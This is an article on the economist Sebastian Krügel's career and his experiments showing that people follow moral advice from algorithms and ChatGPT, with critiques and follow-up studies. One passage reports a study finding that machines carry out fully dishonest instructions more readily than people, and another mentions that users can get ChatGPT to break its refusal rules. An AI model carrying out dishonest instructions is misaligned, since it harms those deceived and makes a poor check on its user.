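# Sebastian Krügel: career and research on how people take moral advice from machines

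## Training in economics and experimental methods, to 2020

Sebastian Krügel is a German economist and AI ethicist at the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart. Krügel is known for experiments in which people followed moral advice from algorithms and chatbots, including ChatGPT, even when they had little reason to trust it. Krügel came to this subject fairly late, after working in economics until 2020, and the later studies use methods from those years.

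### Jena, Fullerton and Giessen

Krügel earned a diploma in business and engineering from the University of Applied Sciences in Jena in 2005. According to the curriculum vitae on the University of Hohenheim's page *Dr. Dr. Sebastian Krügel*, Krügel then earned an M.A. in economics from California State University, Fullerton, in 2008. That year Krügel joined the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Jena, as a research fellow until 2013 and then as a research associate until 2015. Friedrich Schiller University in Jena awarded Krügel a doctorate in economics, with the highest distinction, in 2013. From 2015 to 2020 Krügel worked at the Chair of Behavioral and Institutional Economics at Justus Liebig University in Giessen.

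Jena was a good place to learn experimental economics, which studies economic behaviour through controlled experiments where people make decisions, usually for real money. Werner Güth directed a group at the institute. He and two colleagues had devised the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or refuse it, leaving both with nothing.

Krügel appears to have published little in this period. EconBiz, a search portal for economics literature, lists five items from 2012 to 2016 under his name, though this is not a full bibliography. His curriculum vitae does not include the title of his dissertation. Jan Philipp Krügel, also an economist, is a different person.

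### How the experiments work

To test whether advice changes people's judgments, a researcher can write two or more versions of the same situation, called conditions, and randomly assign each participant to one. Comparing people who sought advice with people who did not would not answer the question, because the two groups may have differed from the start. With enough participants, random assignment spreads age, temperament and prior opinion about evenly across the conditions. If the answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference between the versions caused it. This inference holds only for averages, since nobody can observe what the same participant would have answered in another condition.

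Economists use money in experiments so that participants bear the consequences of their choices, because they think people's answers are less reliable when nothing depends on them. But a smoker who is asked for the smallest sum they would accept to put off a cigarette has good reason to name a high figure. A common remedy is to draw a price at random after the smoker has answered. If the price is at least as high as the stated minimum, the smoker receives the price and waits; if it is lower, there is no deal. Overstating the minimum risks losing a deal the smoker would have liked, and understating it risks a deal the smoker would regret, so the smoker does best to answer truthfully. Moral judgments are hard to study this way because a dilemma has no agreed answer to reward and experimenters cannot stage a fatal accident. Research on moral advice therefore relies heavily on what people say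 about hypothetical cases.

Preregistration means publishing a study's design and planned analysis before collecting the data. If no effect exists, a researcher who runs twenty independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold has a 64 percent chance of at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Preregistration guards against this by letting readers check whether the reported test was the one the researcher had planned.

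Economists have a norm against deceiving participants, while many psychologists accept a cover story if they explain it afterwards. Economists object that deception harms other researchers as well as the participants. People who expect lies stop believing the stated rules and payments, so the experimenter no longer knows what decision they think they are making. Most economists accept withholding information, such as the purpose of the study, but not making false statements.

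### The switch and bridge dilemmas

Much of Krügel's later work on moral advice uses two thought experiments from philosophy. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people consider diverting the trolley acceptable. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, which kills the stranger. Most people consider pushing the stranger wrong, although the size of this majority varies with the country and the wording.

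Both cases weigh one death against five. A common explanation for the different verdicts is that the death on the side track is a side effect of saving the five, while the person on the bridge is used as the means of saving them. Another is the physical act of pushing. For a study of advice, the contrast matters more than its explanation, because the same recommendation (sacrifice one to save five) matches most people's judgment in one dilemma and goes against it in the other.

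### Which of a person's preferences counts

Krügel's research on advice raises the question of whether a participant who changes a judgment after hearing advice has made an error. He and Matthias Uhl, another former researcher at the Jena institute, had already worked on a related question in economics: when people change their minds, which of their preferences is the real one? *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict*, a theoretical paper, gives their fullest answer. It appeared as a working paper in January 2021 and in a journal two years later.

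*The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior* (Krügel and Uhl, 2023) starts from a familiar pattern in which a person makes a plan and drops it when the time comes, although no new information has arrived. Economists have two standard diagnoses, which differ on whether the earlier plan or the later wish is what the person truly wants. Under "present bias", the person gives in to immediate gratification, so the mistake happens at the moment of consumption and the earlier plan is the true preference. "Projection bias" places the mistake in the planning, when the person wrongly assumes that today's tastes will persist, and so treats the later wish as the true one.

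Their main example is a 1998 field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. Office workers chose a healthy snack, such as an apple, or an unhealthy one, such as a chocolate bar, for delivery at a set time one week later. The experimenters varied whether the workers were hungry or satiated when they chose, and whether they would be hungry or satiated when the snack arrived. A week later the experimenters pretended to have lost the orders and asked everyone to choose again. Workers who expected to be hungry had ordered unhealthy snacks more often, but so had workers who were hungry while ordering. Workers whose hunger differed between the two occasions changed their choice more often. Read and van Leeuwen concluded that people project their current appetite onto the future.

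Some invented numbers show why Krügel and Uhl are not satisfied. Let chocolate be worth 10 to a hungry worker and 2 to a satiated one, and an apple 6 to both. A satiated worker orders for a hungry afternoon next week. In the standard model of projection bias, which George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin set out in 2003, the predicted value of the chocolate is a weighted average of its value in the two states:

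(1 − α) × 10 + α × 2 = 10 − 8α

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the bias. If α is above one half, the prediction falls below 6 and the worker orders the apple. A week later the worker is hungry and wants the chocolate.

Present bias can produce the same sequence. For example, the chocolate might give a pleasure of 10 when eaten and a health harm of 8 afterwards, while the apple gives a pleasure of 6 and no harm. The usual model multiplies future pleasure and harm by a factor β below 1. A week ahead, both are in the future, so the worker compares 2β for the chocolate with 6β for the apple and orders the apple. At the moment of eating, only the harm is still in the future, so the worker compares 10 − 8β with 6 and chooses the chocolate if β is below one half.

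Another worker might predict next week's craving perfectly and disapprove of it. This worker orders the apple to commit their hungry future self to it. The observed choices are again an apple followed by a chocolate bar.

Because the diagnosis is so uncertain, an outsider can defend opposite policies. They can cite present bias to justify enforcing the worker's order for an apple, or projection bias to justify cancelling it. This is what Krügel and Uhl mean when they write that almost any paternalistic intervention is justifiable, and why they warn that the economist can become a "benevolent despot".

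The snack experiment is less ambiguous than everyday life, though. All the workers ordered one week ahead, so the hungry and satiated workers ordered differently because of how hungry they were when they ordered, not because of the delay alone. We cannot tell from the design whether the satiated workers mispredicted their later appetite or objected to it, because nobody offered them a way to make the order binding. The deception adds to this problem, since a worker who had meant to commit to an apple lost that commitment when the experimenters claimed to have lost the list.

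Krügel and Uhl find a hint of disapproval in a 2008 study of smokers by Michael Sayette and colleagues. Smokers stated the smallest payment they would accept to delay a cigarette by five minutes in a later session, when they would have gone at least twelve hours without nicotine. Those who had recently smoked asked for less than those already craving a cigarette, and they raised their demands more when the later session came. Yet they were not significantly worse at predicting how strong their urge would be, so perhaps they foresaw the craving and did not want to give it weight. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a non-significant difference does not prove that the predictions were equally good, and urge ratings and prices measure different things.

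Krügel and Uhl also raise a conceptual objection. Projection bias is a false belief, so it should fade with experience. For it to explain why someone keeps ordering salad for the next day's lunch and regretting it, that person must forget the regret each time. Krügel and Uhl find this implausible in a person whom the model otherwise treats as fully rational. They doubt that projection bias extends as far as its proponents think, though they do not deny that it exists.

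They instead treat a person as several selves with different preferences, none more authentic than the others. They borrow the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who as a boy saw a film about an Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen up by sleeping with one blanket fewer. He made the decision at bedtime, when he was warm. The cold boy who woke in the night was too cold to fetch the blanket and swore to put it back, but the next evening the warm boy decided again. On this view, the person has a conflict to manage, and there is no error for an outsider to correct.

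Krügel and Uhl had tried to test the idea while Krügel was in Giessen. For *Choices with Delayed Consequences*, a 2016 working paper, they ran a framed field experiment, in which participants know they are in a study but decide about something from ordinary life. They added an option to commit, which was crucial because someone who disagrees with their future self may well want to restrict that self's choices, while someone who only wants to please it has no reason to. The results suggested that people are unwilling to disregard their preferences at the time of the decision, and that two far-sighted selves can be in conflict. In the abstract, they also questioned the main justification of paternalism, which they did not do in the abstract of the 2017 conference version, *Pleasing or Fighting Future Tastes?*.

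In *Is only one of my selves authentic?* (2023), Krügel and Uhl report an experiment on getting up early, in which people's rested and unrested selves disagreed about the value of morning sleep. The passage of time could not explain the disagreement. In the theoretical paper, they say this is the only study that has tried to separate the effect of time from that of a person's state. One experiment on sleep is limited evidence for a general view of the person, and they call for more studies in other settings.

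In defence of paternalism, Julian Le Grand argued in 2018 that government may represent the future individuals who suffer from the decisions of the present self. Economists would call that suffering an externality, a harm that one party imposes on another. Krügel and Uhl answer that each self can burden the other, since the satiated self who orders the apple also burdens the hungry self who has to eat it, and that deciding who holds the right is a matter for politics. This answer is convincing for snacks, where hunger and satiety alternate. It is much weaker for smoking, which lacks the symmetry the argument depends on, because a person with lung disease at sixty can do nothing to the smoker of twenty-five.

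A model that divides a person into selves can still favour one of them. *Want-Should Conflict*, a 2015 book chapter on self-control, also splits the person into a "want" self and a "should" self, and reviews interventions that help the "should" self to prevail. Krügel and Uhl acknowledge that behavioural paternalists often use such models, but object that these writers still treat one self as the real person. There may be grounds for doing so, however. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2024) argue that an account of what makes someone the same person over time can inform which preference should have authority. If they are right, the claim that the selves are equal needs its own defence.

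The step from "hard to tell apart" to "almost any intervention" is also open to challenge, because it assumes that policymakers may choose a diagnosis without testing it. A careful paternalist can accept the burden of proof and offer people a way to bind themselves, as Krügel and Uhl did in 2016, before deciding whether anything stronger is justified. Other paternalists argue directly from health or length of life, so their case does not depend on which preference is the true one. They still have to explain why health should outrank what a person wants.

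## Munich and Ingolstadt: trust in algorithms as moral advisers, 2020 to 2023

Krügel left Giessen in 2020 for the Technical University of Munich, where he spent about a year as a senior research associate in the "Ethics of Digitalization" group. According to the University of Hohenheim, he moved in 2021 to AImotion Bavaria, part of Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, and stayed until 2024.

He worked with Matthias Uhl at both places. Uhl had led the Munich group since 2017, according to TU München's *PD Dr. Matthias Uhl*. By December 2021 Uhl was a professor in Ingolstadt. A press release from bidt (2021), a Bavarian institute that funds research on digital technology, gives his field as the societal implications and ethical aspects of AI, and bidt's *Dr. Sebastian Krügel* lists Krügel at Uhl's chair. Uhl had been a doctoral student in Jena from 2008 to 2011, with a dissertation on multiple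 selves, and he and Krügel had been writing papers together since at least 2016.

Andreas Ostermaier, of the University of Southern Denmark, was the third author of the studies that followed. He probably came to the group through Uhl, since the two had published a paper in 2017 on how public scrutiny affects ethical behaviour.

Uhl's group had mostly studied distrust. One strand of its research dealt with society's resistance to digital technology, which bidt's *Ethics of Digitization* attributes largely to prejudice against using computers in new areas. WCGE's *Responsibility and Retribution, or Why We Mistrust Algorithms* reports that Uhl, in a talk to doctoral students, cited studies in which most respondents felt uneasy about decisions made by software alone. The first experiments with Krügel and Ostermaier suggested that people might instead trust algorithms too much.

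### Zombies in the loop

In three preregistered online experiments in March 2021, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found little evidence that people trust AI only if it is trustworthy. Governments and companies often give this as a reason why AI has to be trustworthy. The experiments are reported in *Zombies in the Loop* (2022).

Each participant imagined having to choose between a friend and a stranger. In one version, the participant was a recruiter who found the stranger more suitable for a job but felt an obligation to the friend. In the others, the participant was a prosecutor deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, or a health official with one place to fill on a kidney waiting list. The software then randomly chose whether an adviser called it acceptable or unacceptable to favour the friend. Participants were promised that nobody would ever learn whether they had followed the advice.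 They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that they would favour the stranger.

The experiments differed in what participants read about the adviser. In the first, the adviser was either an impartial person or an algorithm that imitated the judgments of impartial people. In the second, participants read that nobody knew what the algorithm's advice was based on. In the third, the adviser was either a convicted criminal or an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals. The researchers recruited 2,017 US residents, paid each $1.25 for about five minutes, and analysed the answers of the 1,593 who passed a comprehension question.

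In the table, the shift is the difference in average rating between participants who heard that favouring the friend was acceptable and those who heard that it was not. In the last two columns, any rating below 50 counts as a choice for the friend.

| Adviser | Participants | Shift towards the friend (points) | Chose the friend after "unacceptable" | Chose the friend after "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
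| Impartial person | 310 | 16.0 | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 323 | 12.8 | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 309 | 11.0 | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 321 | 17.5 | 15% | 36% |
| Convicted criminal | 330 | 1.6 (not significant) | 28% | 27% |

Participants ignored advice from a criminal, so they did not follow whatever advice they read. But an algorithm that imitated criminals influenced them about as much as an impartial person did. Krügel and colleagues concluded that people trust AI advisers too much, and that telling them about the training data does not prevent this.

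"Zombies" is too strong a word for these participants, though. Even when the algorithm built on criminals approved of favouring the friend, 64 percent chose the stranger, and Krügel and his co-authors acknowledge that people did not follow the advice slavishly. Because every participant received advice, the experiments show how much choices differed between people given opposite recommendations, but not what they would have decided alone.

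The evidence that algorithms had some influence is stronger than the evidence that they had as much influence as human advisers. In the first experiment, the algorithm's effect was about 3 points smaller than the human adviser's, with a standard error of about 5, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 points smaller to about 7 points larger.

The gap between the criminal and the algorithm is much larger, at about 16 points, but the study's design weakens this comparison. The researchers ran the algorithm conditions first and the human ones afterwards, so they did not randomly assign participants to a human or an algorithm. Well over half of those who heard from the criminal were men, compared with about 40 percent of those who heard from the algorithm. When the researchers adjusted for sex, age and several attitudes, the gap was still about 14 points, so the difference in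 sex probably does not explain it. Another possible explanation is that the criminal was one person while the algorithm was built on the judgments of many, and participants may have thought that individual quirks would cancel out.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning explains why participants in the second experiment followed the algorithm's advice. Choosing between friendship and duty is unpleasant, advice offers some relief, and people who know nothing about an algorithm can assume that it is sound. This explanation fits the third experiment less well, because participants there knew something bad about the algorithm. They also did not follow the criminal's advice, although it offered the same relief.

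The researchers also asked participants whether they would have judged differently without the advice. About a quarter said yes, while more than half thought that most other participants would have. Krügel and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that people underestimate how easily advice sways them. But participants may have been roughly right about the advice's effect on themselves and overestimated its effect on others. Reversing an algorithm's advice changed the share choosing the friend by 11 to 21 percentage points, so a quarter is not obviously too low. The true share of people affected could be higher, because these are net changes and a rating can move without crossing 50.

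The paper proposes digital literacy as a remedy, meaning that people should learn what AI systems can and cannot do. The same authors added a second remedy after their experiments with ChatGPT.

### Partners in crime

A person who overrules a machine has to notice that something is wrong and want to put it right. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied what happens when the person gains from the machine's bad decision.

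They used a version of the "power-to-take" game, which Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023), in *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, set out in slides for a seminar. In the basic game, Player B decides how much to take from Player A's 10 units. If B takes x, A keeps 10 − x. The researchers then added a second decision-maker, who names an amount y, and B receives only the smaller of the two amounts:

B receives min(x, y), and A keeps 10 − min(x, y)

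If B asks for 8 and an algorithm names 5, B gets 5 and A keeps 5. The second decision-maker can lower a greedy request but cannot raise it.

In one arrangement, the algorithm could restrain B's request. B and the algorithm each named an amount in the same step, so B did not know whether the algorithm would do so. In a comparison condition, another person, Player C, took the algorithm's place. B requested similar amounts in both conditions.

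In the other arrangement, the algorithm named an amount first, and B could then correct it. If the algorithm named 8, B could protect A by naming 5, but would give up 3 units. People in this position tended to take advantage of the algorithm's bad decisions. When they knew that the algorithm would not hold them back, they asked for more. In the abstract, the authors report the direction of these results but not their size, or how often people corrected the algorithm.

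They advise designers to let the person make the decision and have the machine check it. In the game, this makes sense because a limit on the amount works even if the person is greedy. But someone has to choose the limit, and a limit of 9 would hardly protect Player A, so whoever designs the algorithm now has to answer the moral question.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reported that machines are often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Those machines were following orders, not checking anyone's decisions, but the finding is another reason for caution because a machine that does what its user wants would be a poor check on that user.

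### What this means for the human in the loop

Policymakers often respond to worries about AI by putting a human in the loop, a person who can review or overrule the machine's decision. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, for example, treat human oversight as part of trustworthy AI. *Zombies in the Loop* casts doubt on whether this person will be suspicious enough, and *Algorithms as partners in crime* casts doubt on whether they will act when doing so is against their own interest. In their slides, Ostermaier and colleagues call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea", because it makes people feel better about AI while the AI still mostly makes the decision.

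Digital literacy might teach people who trust algorithms too easily to be more careful, but it does not help when someone sees that a split is unfair and keeps the money. A simpler solution is to make sure that reviewers do not profit from the errors they are supposed to catch. Many reviewers already have no such stake, so the game applies better to a salesperson on commission who reviews an algorithm's prices than to a civil servant who reviews its benefit decisions.

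*Zombies in the Loop* is also a rather indirect test of oversight. Participants made one imaginary decision in a few minutes, for a fixed payment, and answered to nobody. The promise of secrecy was a sensible way to keep them from feeling watched, but it removed one of the main reasons a real reviewer would be careful. The advice came without an argument, so they could not judge its quality. They also never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In other research, people quickly lost confidence in algorithms after seeing them err. Krügel and colleagues reply that many decisions bring no such feedback, and that people find it harder to agree on whether moral advice was wrong than on whether a forecast was. This reply is good for dilemmas like theirs but weaker for a reviewer who sees hundreds of similar cases.

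Other experiments suggest that the basic effect extends beyond friends and strangers. *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023) found that advice encouraging dishonesty worked as well from AI as from a person, and that disclosing the source did not reduce its influence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their judgments when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

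However, following AI advice is not always a mistake. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared answers from the language model GPT-4 with those of *The New York Times*'s ethics columnist. The 187 participants rated the two about equally useful, and 57 percent preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose.

A good deal of evidence also suggests that people distrust moral advice from machines. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that Myers and Everett (2025) found a significant aversion to artificial moral advisers in four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. This does not necessarily contradict Krügel's results, since people can be swayed by an adviser they dislike. Myers and Everett studied how people perceive and trust an adviser, while Krügel and colleagues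 measured whether its advice changed a judgment.

The same distinction matters for *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting. Participants often questioned the robot's moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But people swayed by advice may also give their own reasons, so these comments cannot show how much the robot influenced participants.

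*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of research on teams of people and AI, poses a more direct challenge. In a training scenario for drone operators, participants were more willing to accept an AI's advice when it adhered to ethical principles than when it disregarded them. So people seem to care whether an AI adviser deserves trust, at least when they can see how it behaves. Krügel's participants had only a description of where the advice came from, and a reasonable person could defend either answer about the friend. His experiments therefore do not show whether people would follow an algorithm that recommended something plainly wrong, which is when having a human in the loop matters most.

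## Moral advice from ChatGPT: the experiments of 2022 and 2023

The algorithms in Krügel's earlier experiments gave participants a verdict without a reason. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, could generate fluent arguments for its advice, which might have made the advice more persuasive or exposed its weaknesses. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl collected data on this question within three weeks of the release.

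### The first experiment

On 14 December the researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, describe the arguments as well phrased "but not particularly deep". They do not report how often ChatGPT took each side. Because the wording varied, we also cannot tell whether the phrasing or chance decided the answer. Pablo Haya, a computational linguist in Madrid who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), attributed the inconsistency to the phrasing, but added that for practical purposes such advice is essentially random.

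The researchers kept three answers for the sacrifice and three against. On 21 December they recruited 1,851 US residents online and showed each of them one of the six answers with either the switch dilemma (divert the trolley) or the bridge dilemma (push the stranger). Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others read the same text attributed to an unnamed "moral advisor", with every reference to ChatGPT removed. The experiment had 24 conditions, one for each combination of dilemma, source and answer.

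Participants then judged whether the sacrifice was right. Afterwards they had to identify who had advised them and what the advice had been. As preregistered, the researchers analysed only the answers of the 767 people (41 percent) who got both questions right.

In the bridge dilemma, 63 percent of participants approved of pushing the stranger after reading advice from ChatGPT in favor of it, and 25 percent after reading advice against it. With the moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 percent. The advice therefore determined which side the majority took. It also shifted judgments in the switch dilemma for both sources (p < 0.001 for each).

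Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the advice's influence, but the 80 percent figure alone does not show this. In the bridge dilemma, approval rates differed by 38 percentage points depending on which of ChatGPT's two recommendations participants received. If the approval rate without advice was between those two rates, the advice changed about 19 percent of judgments on average, close to the 20 percent of participants who said they would have judged differently.

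Participants' answers about what they would have decided without advice are better evidence. If the people swayed by the advice had recognised its influence, these hypothetical judgments would have been the same whichever advice they received. The judgments still differed in all four comparisons (p < 0.01), and participants discounted a significant part of the effect only in the bridge dilemma with the human adviser. Some may have wanted to stand by an answer they had just given. Participants were less sure about others than about themselves, and only 67 percent thought that the other participants would have judged the same without advice. 79 percent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

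### "Corrupts" and the headlines

The abstract of the journal article says that ChatGPT "corrupts rather than improves" its users' moral judgment. The abstract of the January preprint, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), said only that ChatGPT "threatens to corrupt" it. Newspapers and websites picked up the stronger version in April 2023. TheWrap used the verb in its headline, *ChatGPT Can 'Corrupt' a Person's Moral Judgment, New Study Finds*, and The Daily Beast went further with *ChatGPT May Be Able to Convince You Killing a Person Is OK*.

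"Corrupts" is too strong a word for what the experiment can support. Corrupting a judgment means making it worse, and the trolley dilemmas have no agreed answer to measure that against. In the bridge dilemma, half of ChatGPT's answers argued for what most people already think. The experiment does show that people's judgments shifted toward the answer they were given, even though it could just as well have argued the opposite, and that is reason enough for concern.

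### Problems with the first experiment

The most obvious weakness is the loss of 59 percent of the sample. The researchers had announced the exclusion rule in advance, so they did not choose it to suit the results. But random assignment makes the groups comparable only if everyone stays in, and the comprehension questions came after the advice and the judgment. If people who disagreed with the advice were more likely to misremember it, the remaining participants would look more compliant than the original sample.

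The exclusions also limit whom the result describes. If the people who failed the questions had not taken in the advice and it had no effect on them, ChatGPT's effect in the bridge dilemma would be about 16 points across the whole sample (0.41 × 38). The 38-point figure may still be the better guide to real users, who have asked for the advice and presumably read it.

Like the earlier experiments, this one had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether both recommendations changed people's judgments or only one did. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added such a group in Japan. Of these 111 people, 50.5 percent approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5 percent of pushing the stranger. If a similar share of Americans would approve of pushing without advice, nearly all of the effect in Krügel's bridge dilemma came from ChatGPT's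 advice in favour of pushing.

However, Ikeda could not reproduce the bridge result. Among 1,814 further participants, advice from GPT-4 changed judgments in the switch dilemma, but approval in the bridge dilemma did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.306). Ikeda suggests that logical advice does little to change a judgment driven by strong negative feelings, and that Japanese participants may be especially hard to persuade in such cases.

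Attention could be part of the explanation, since Ikeda analysed everyone's answers while Krügel and colleagues kept only people who remembered the advice. It is probably not the whole explanation, because even a 16-point effect should have been detectable with more than 100 people per condition. The advice also differed. Ikeda asked GPT-4 to argue for each side and chose texts that eight students had rated as about equally persuasive. The larger of the two effects in the American study is therefore less certain than the smaller one.

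Krügel and colleagues also write that the effect of the advice was "almost the same" whether or not they disclosed ChatGPT as the source. In the switch dilemma, the test found no significant difference (p = 0.622). But in the bridge dilemma, the human adviser shifted approval by 55 points and ChatGPT by 38, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.054). The published percentages and test statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval for this difference from about zero to about 35 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a very large one.

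Later studies have not settled the matter. Wolff, in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers across four studies. But participants in *A moral Turing test* agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had actually written them. The label may matter more for whether people agree with a justification than for whether it changes their judgment.

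### Advice without arguments

The first experiment left open why people follow a chatbot's moral advice. A chatbot has no obvious moral authority, but it can produce plausible arguments, which might persuade people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this by removing the arguments from some of the advice. They ran the experiment in May 2023 and posted the paper in January 2025. The 1,269 participants read about a single sacrificial dilemma and received a recommendation, with or without a short justification, again from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser. The preprint does not give the number of people recruited, so it is unclear whether this sample had shrunk as much as the first.

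With arguments, 70 percent of participants approved of the sacrifice when ChatGPT recommended it and 27 percent when it advised against it. Without arguments, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. The difference was therefore 54 points without arguments and 43 points with them. When the advice came from the moral adviser, adding arguments also did not make participants more likely to follow it.

Krügel and colleagues infer that people use advice as an easy way out of a dilemma, building on their earlier suggestion that advice brings relief from an unpleasant choice. On this account, chatbots worsen an existing problem because people can get advice from them on almost anything without effort.

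The published version, *Justification optional* (*AI and Ethics*, 2026), is more careful. It says that advice "might" offer an easy escape, whereas the preprint said that it seems to offer one. The caution is sensible, because the authors reached this explanation by ruling out others and did not measure relief. People might also treat a bare recommendation as a sign that somebody has thought the matter through, or give the answer they think the researchers expect.

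Ikeda's data offer some indirect support for the idea that advice mainly relieves people of having to choose. People who find decisions difficult and tend to reconsider them were more likely to say that the advice had changed their answer, while trust in AI made no significant difference. However, these traits explained very little of the variation in who changed their mind.

### Everyday dilemmas and absurd reasons

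Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, criticize the 2023 experiment because participants read a fixed text instead of interacting with a chatbot, and because hardly anyone ever has to decide whether to sacrifice a life. In their own three studies with British participants, they used smaller problems, such as having promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then finding that you could get $300 online.

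In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o that the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. Selfish advice led to judgments about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than altruistic advice did. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable but did not follow his advice significantly more. Landes and colleagues call the two equally persuasive, but their estimate of the difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. The bridge dilemma had the same problem on a larger scale.

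The second study had 490 participants, who judged a dilemma, talked to a chatbot and then judged the dilemma again after reading its advice. The first judgment gave each person a baseline, which Krügel's experiments lacked. The researchers had told the chatbot to be useless for half of the participants. It advised one person whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants noticed and rated this chatbot much lower. But when it then gave a sensible-looking recommendation on the dilemma, its advice shifted their judgments about as much as the good chatbot's did.

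The third study comes closest to the follow-up by Krügel and colleagues. All 663 participants received the selfish recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones (for example, that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200). Giving good reasons worked no better than giving none. The recommendation without reasons moved judgments about 7 points in the selfish direction. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way, a reversal the researchers had not predicted.

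Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it. This fits the idea that people use advice as an easy way out, though they do not accept all advice. However, the study tested this limit with absurd arguments for fairly ordinary selfishness, so it does not show how people would respond to a deeply immoral recommendation backed by reasonable-sounding arguments.

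### From digital to ethical literacy

One remedy is to have chatbots refuse to answer moral questions. Krügel and colleagues were sceptical in the preprint, where they called rules against answering certain questions a "questionable remedy" because users can get ChatGPT to break them. They considered the idea further in the journal article, writing that a chatbot would ideally decline to take a moral stance, or present arguments on both sides with a caveat. But they expected this to work mainly for famous cases such as the trolley dilemma, which a company can easily train a chatbot to recognise. Everyday dilemmas are varied and subtle, and a naive user will not notice when the chatbot has missed one.

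Another remedy is disclosure, or telling people that they are talking to a machine. Krügel and colleagues think people should always be told, but that this is not enough. In an email to The Daily Beast, Krügel warned policymakers against believing that "everything will be fine if we just make AI transparent". Participants who knew the advice came from ChatGPT still differed by 38 points depending on what it had recommended, so disclosure is not enough even if the chatbot has less influence than a human adviser.

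The disclosure in the experiment, however, gave participants no information about ChatGPT's reliability. The chatbot was three weeks old, and many of them had probably never used it. They might have reacted differently if told that the same chatbot had just argued the opposite, but neither experiment tested such a warning.

The authors therefore hope that digital literacy will help, as they did in *Zombies in the Loop*. As a practical example, they suggest asking the chatbot for alternative arguments, and Haya recommended much the same. Haya also pointed out that the study does not report how well participants understood how ChatGPT produces its answers. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether the better-informed participants were harder to sway.

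The follow-up gave the authors a reason to add a second remedy, ethical literacy, which means having thought through one's own moral convictions before receiving advice. If people accept an unreasoned recommendation from a human as readily as from a chatbot, their mistake is not specific to AI, and teaching them about AI will not correct it.

Landes and colleagues' second study supports this step. Its participants had just seen how badly a useless chatbot could fail, a more vivid lesson than most AI courses would offer, and they followed its advice anyway, even though they trusted it less. Ethical literacy is a plausible proposal, but it has not been tested in a comparable way and has no direct evidence behind it. A researcher could measure how settled people's convictions are, or have some of them work through similar cases first, and then see whether advice moves them less.

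### What chatbots advise now

In the follow-up paper, Krügel and colleagues report that ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley dilemma, a case they had predicted would be easy to fix. The fix may not be stable, since Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl found in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) that ChatGPT's advice on the switch and bridge dilemmas had become more utilitarian between versions.

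Models still have trouble with less famous dilemmas. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had four models from 2024 and 2025 judge each post, then reworded the posts without changing the moral conflict. Small, irrelevant edits changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 percent range in which the models contradicted themselves on identical text. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent.

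The form of the question mattered most. When the researchers asked about each case in three different ways, only 35.7 percent of cases received the same verdict each time. Some of this inconsistency is probably measurement error. One of the three formats produced free-form advice that another model sorted into categories, and two human annotators doing the same job agreed on only 66 percent of the answers. Still, the results resemble what Krügel and colleagues saw in 2022, although they used trolley problems and these cases were ordinary quarrels.

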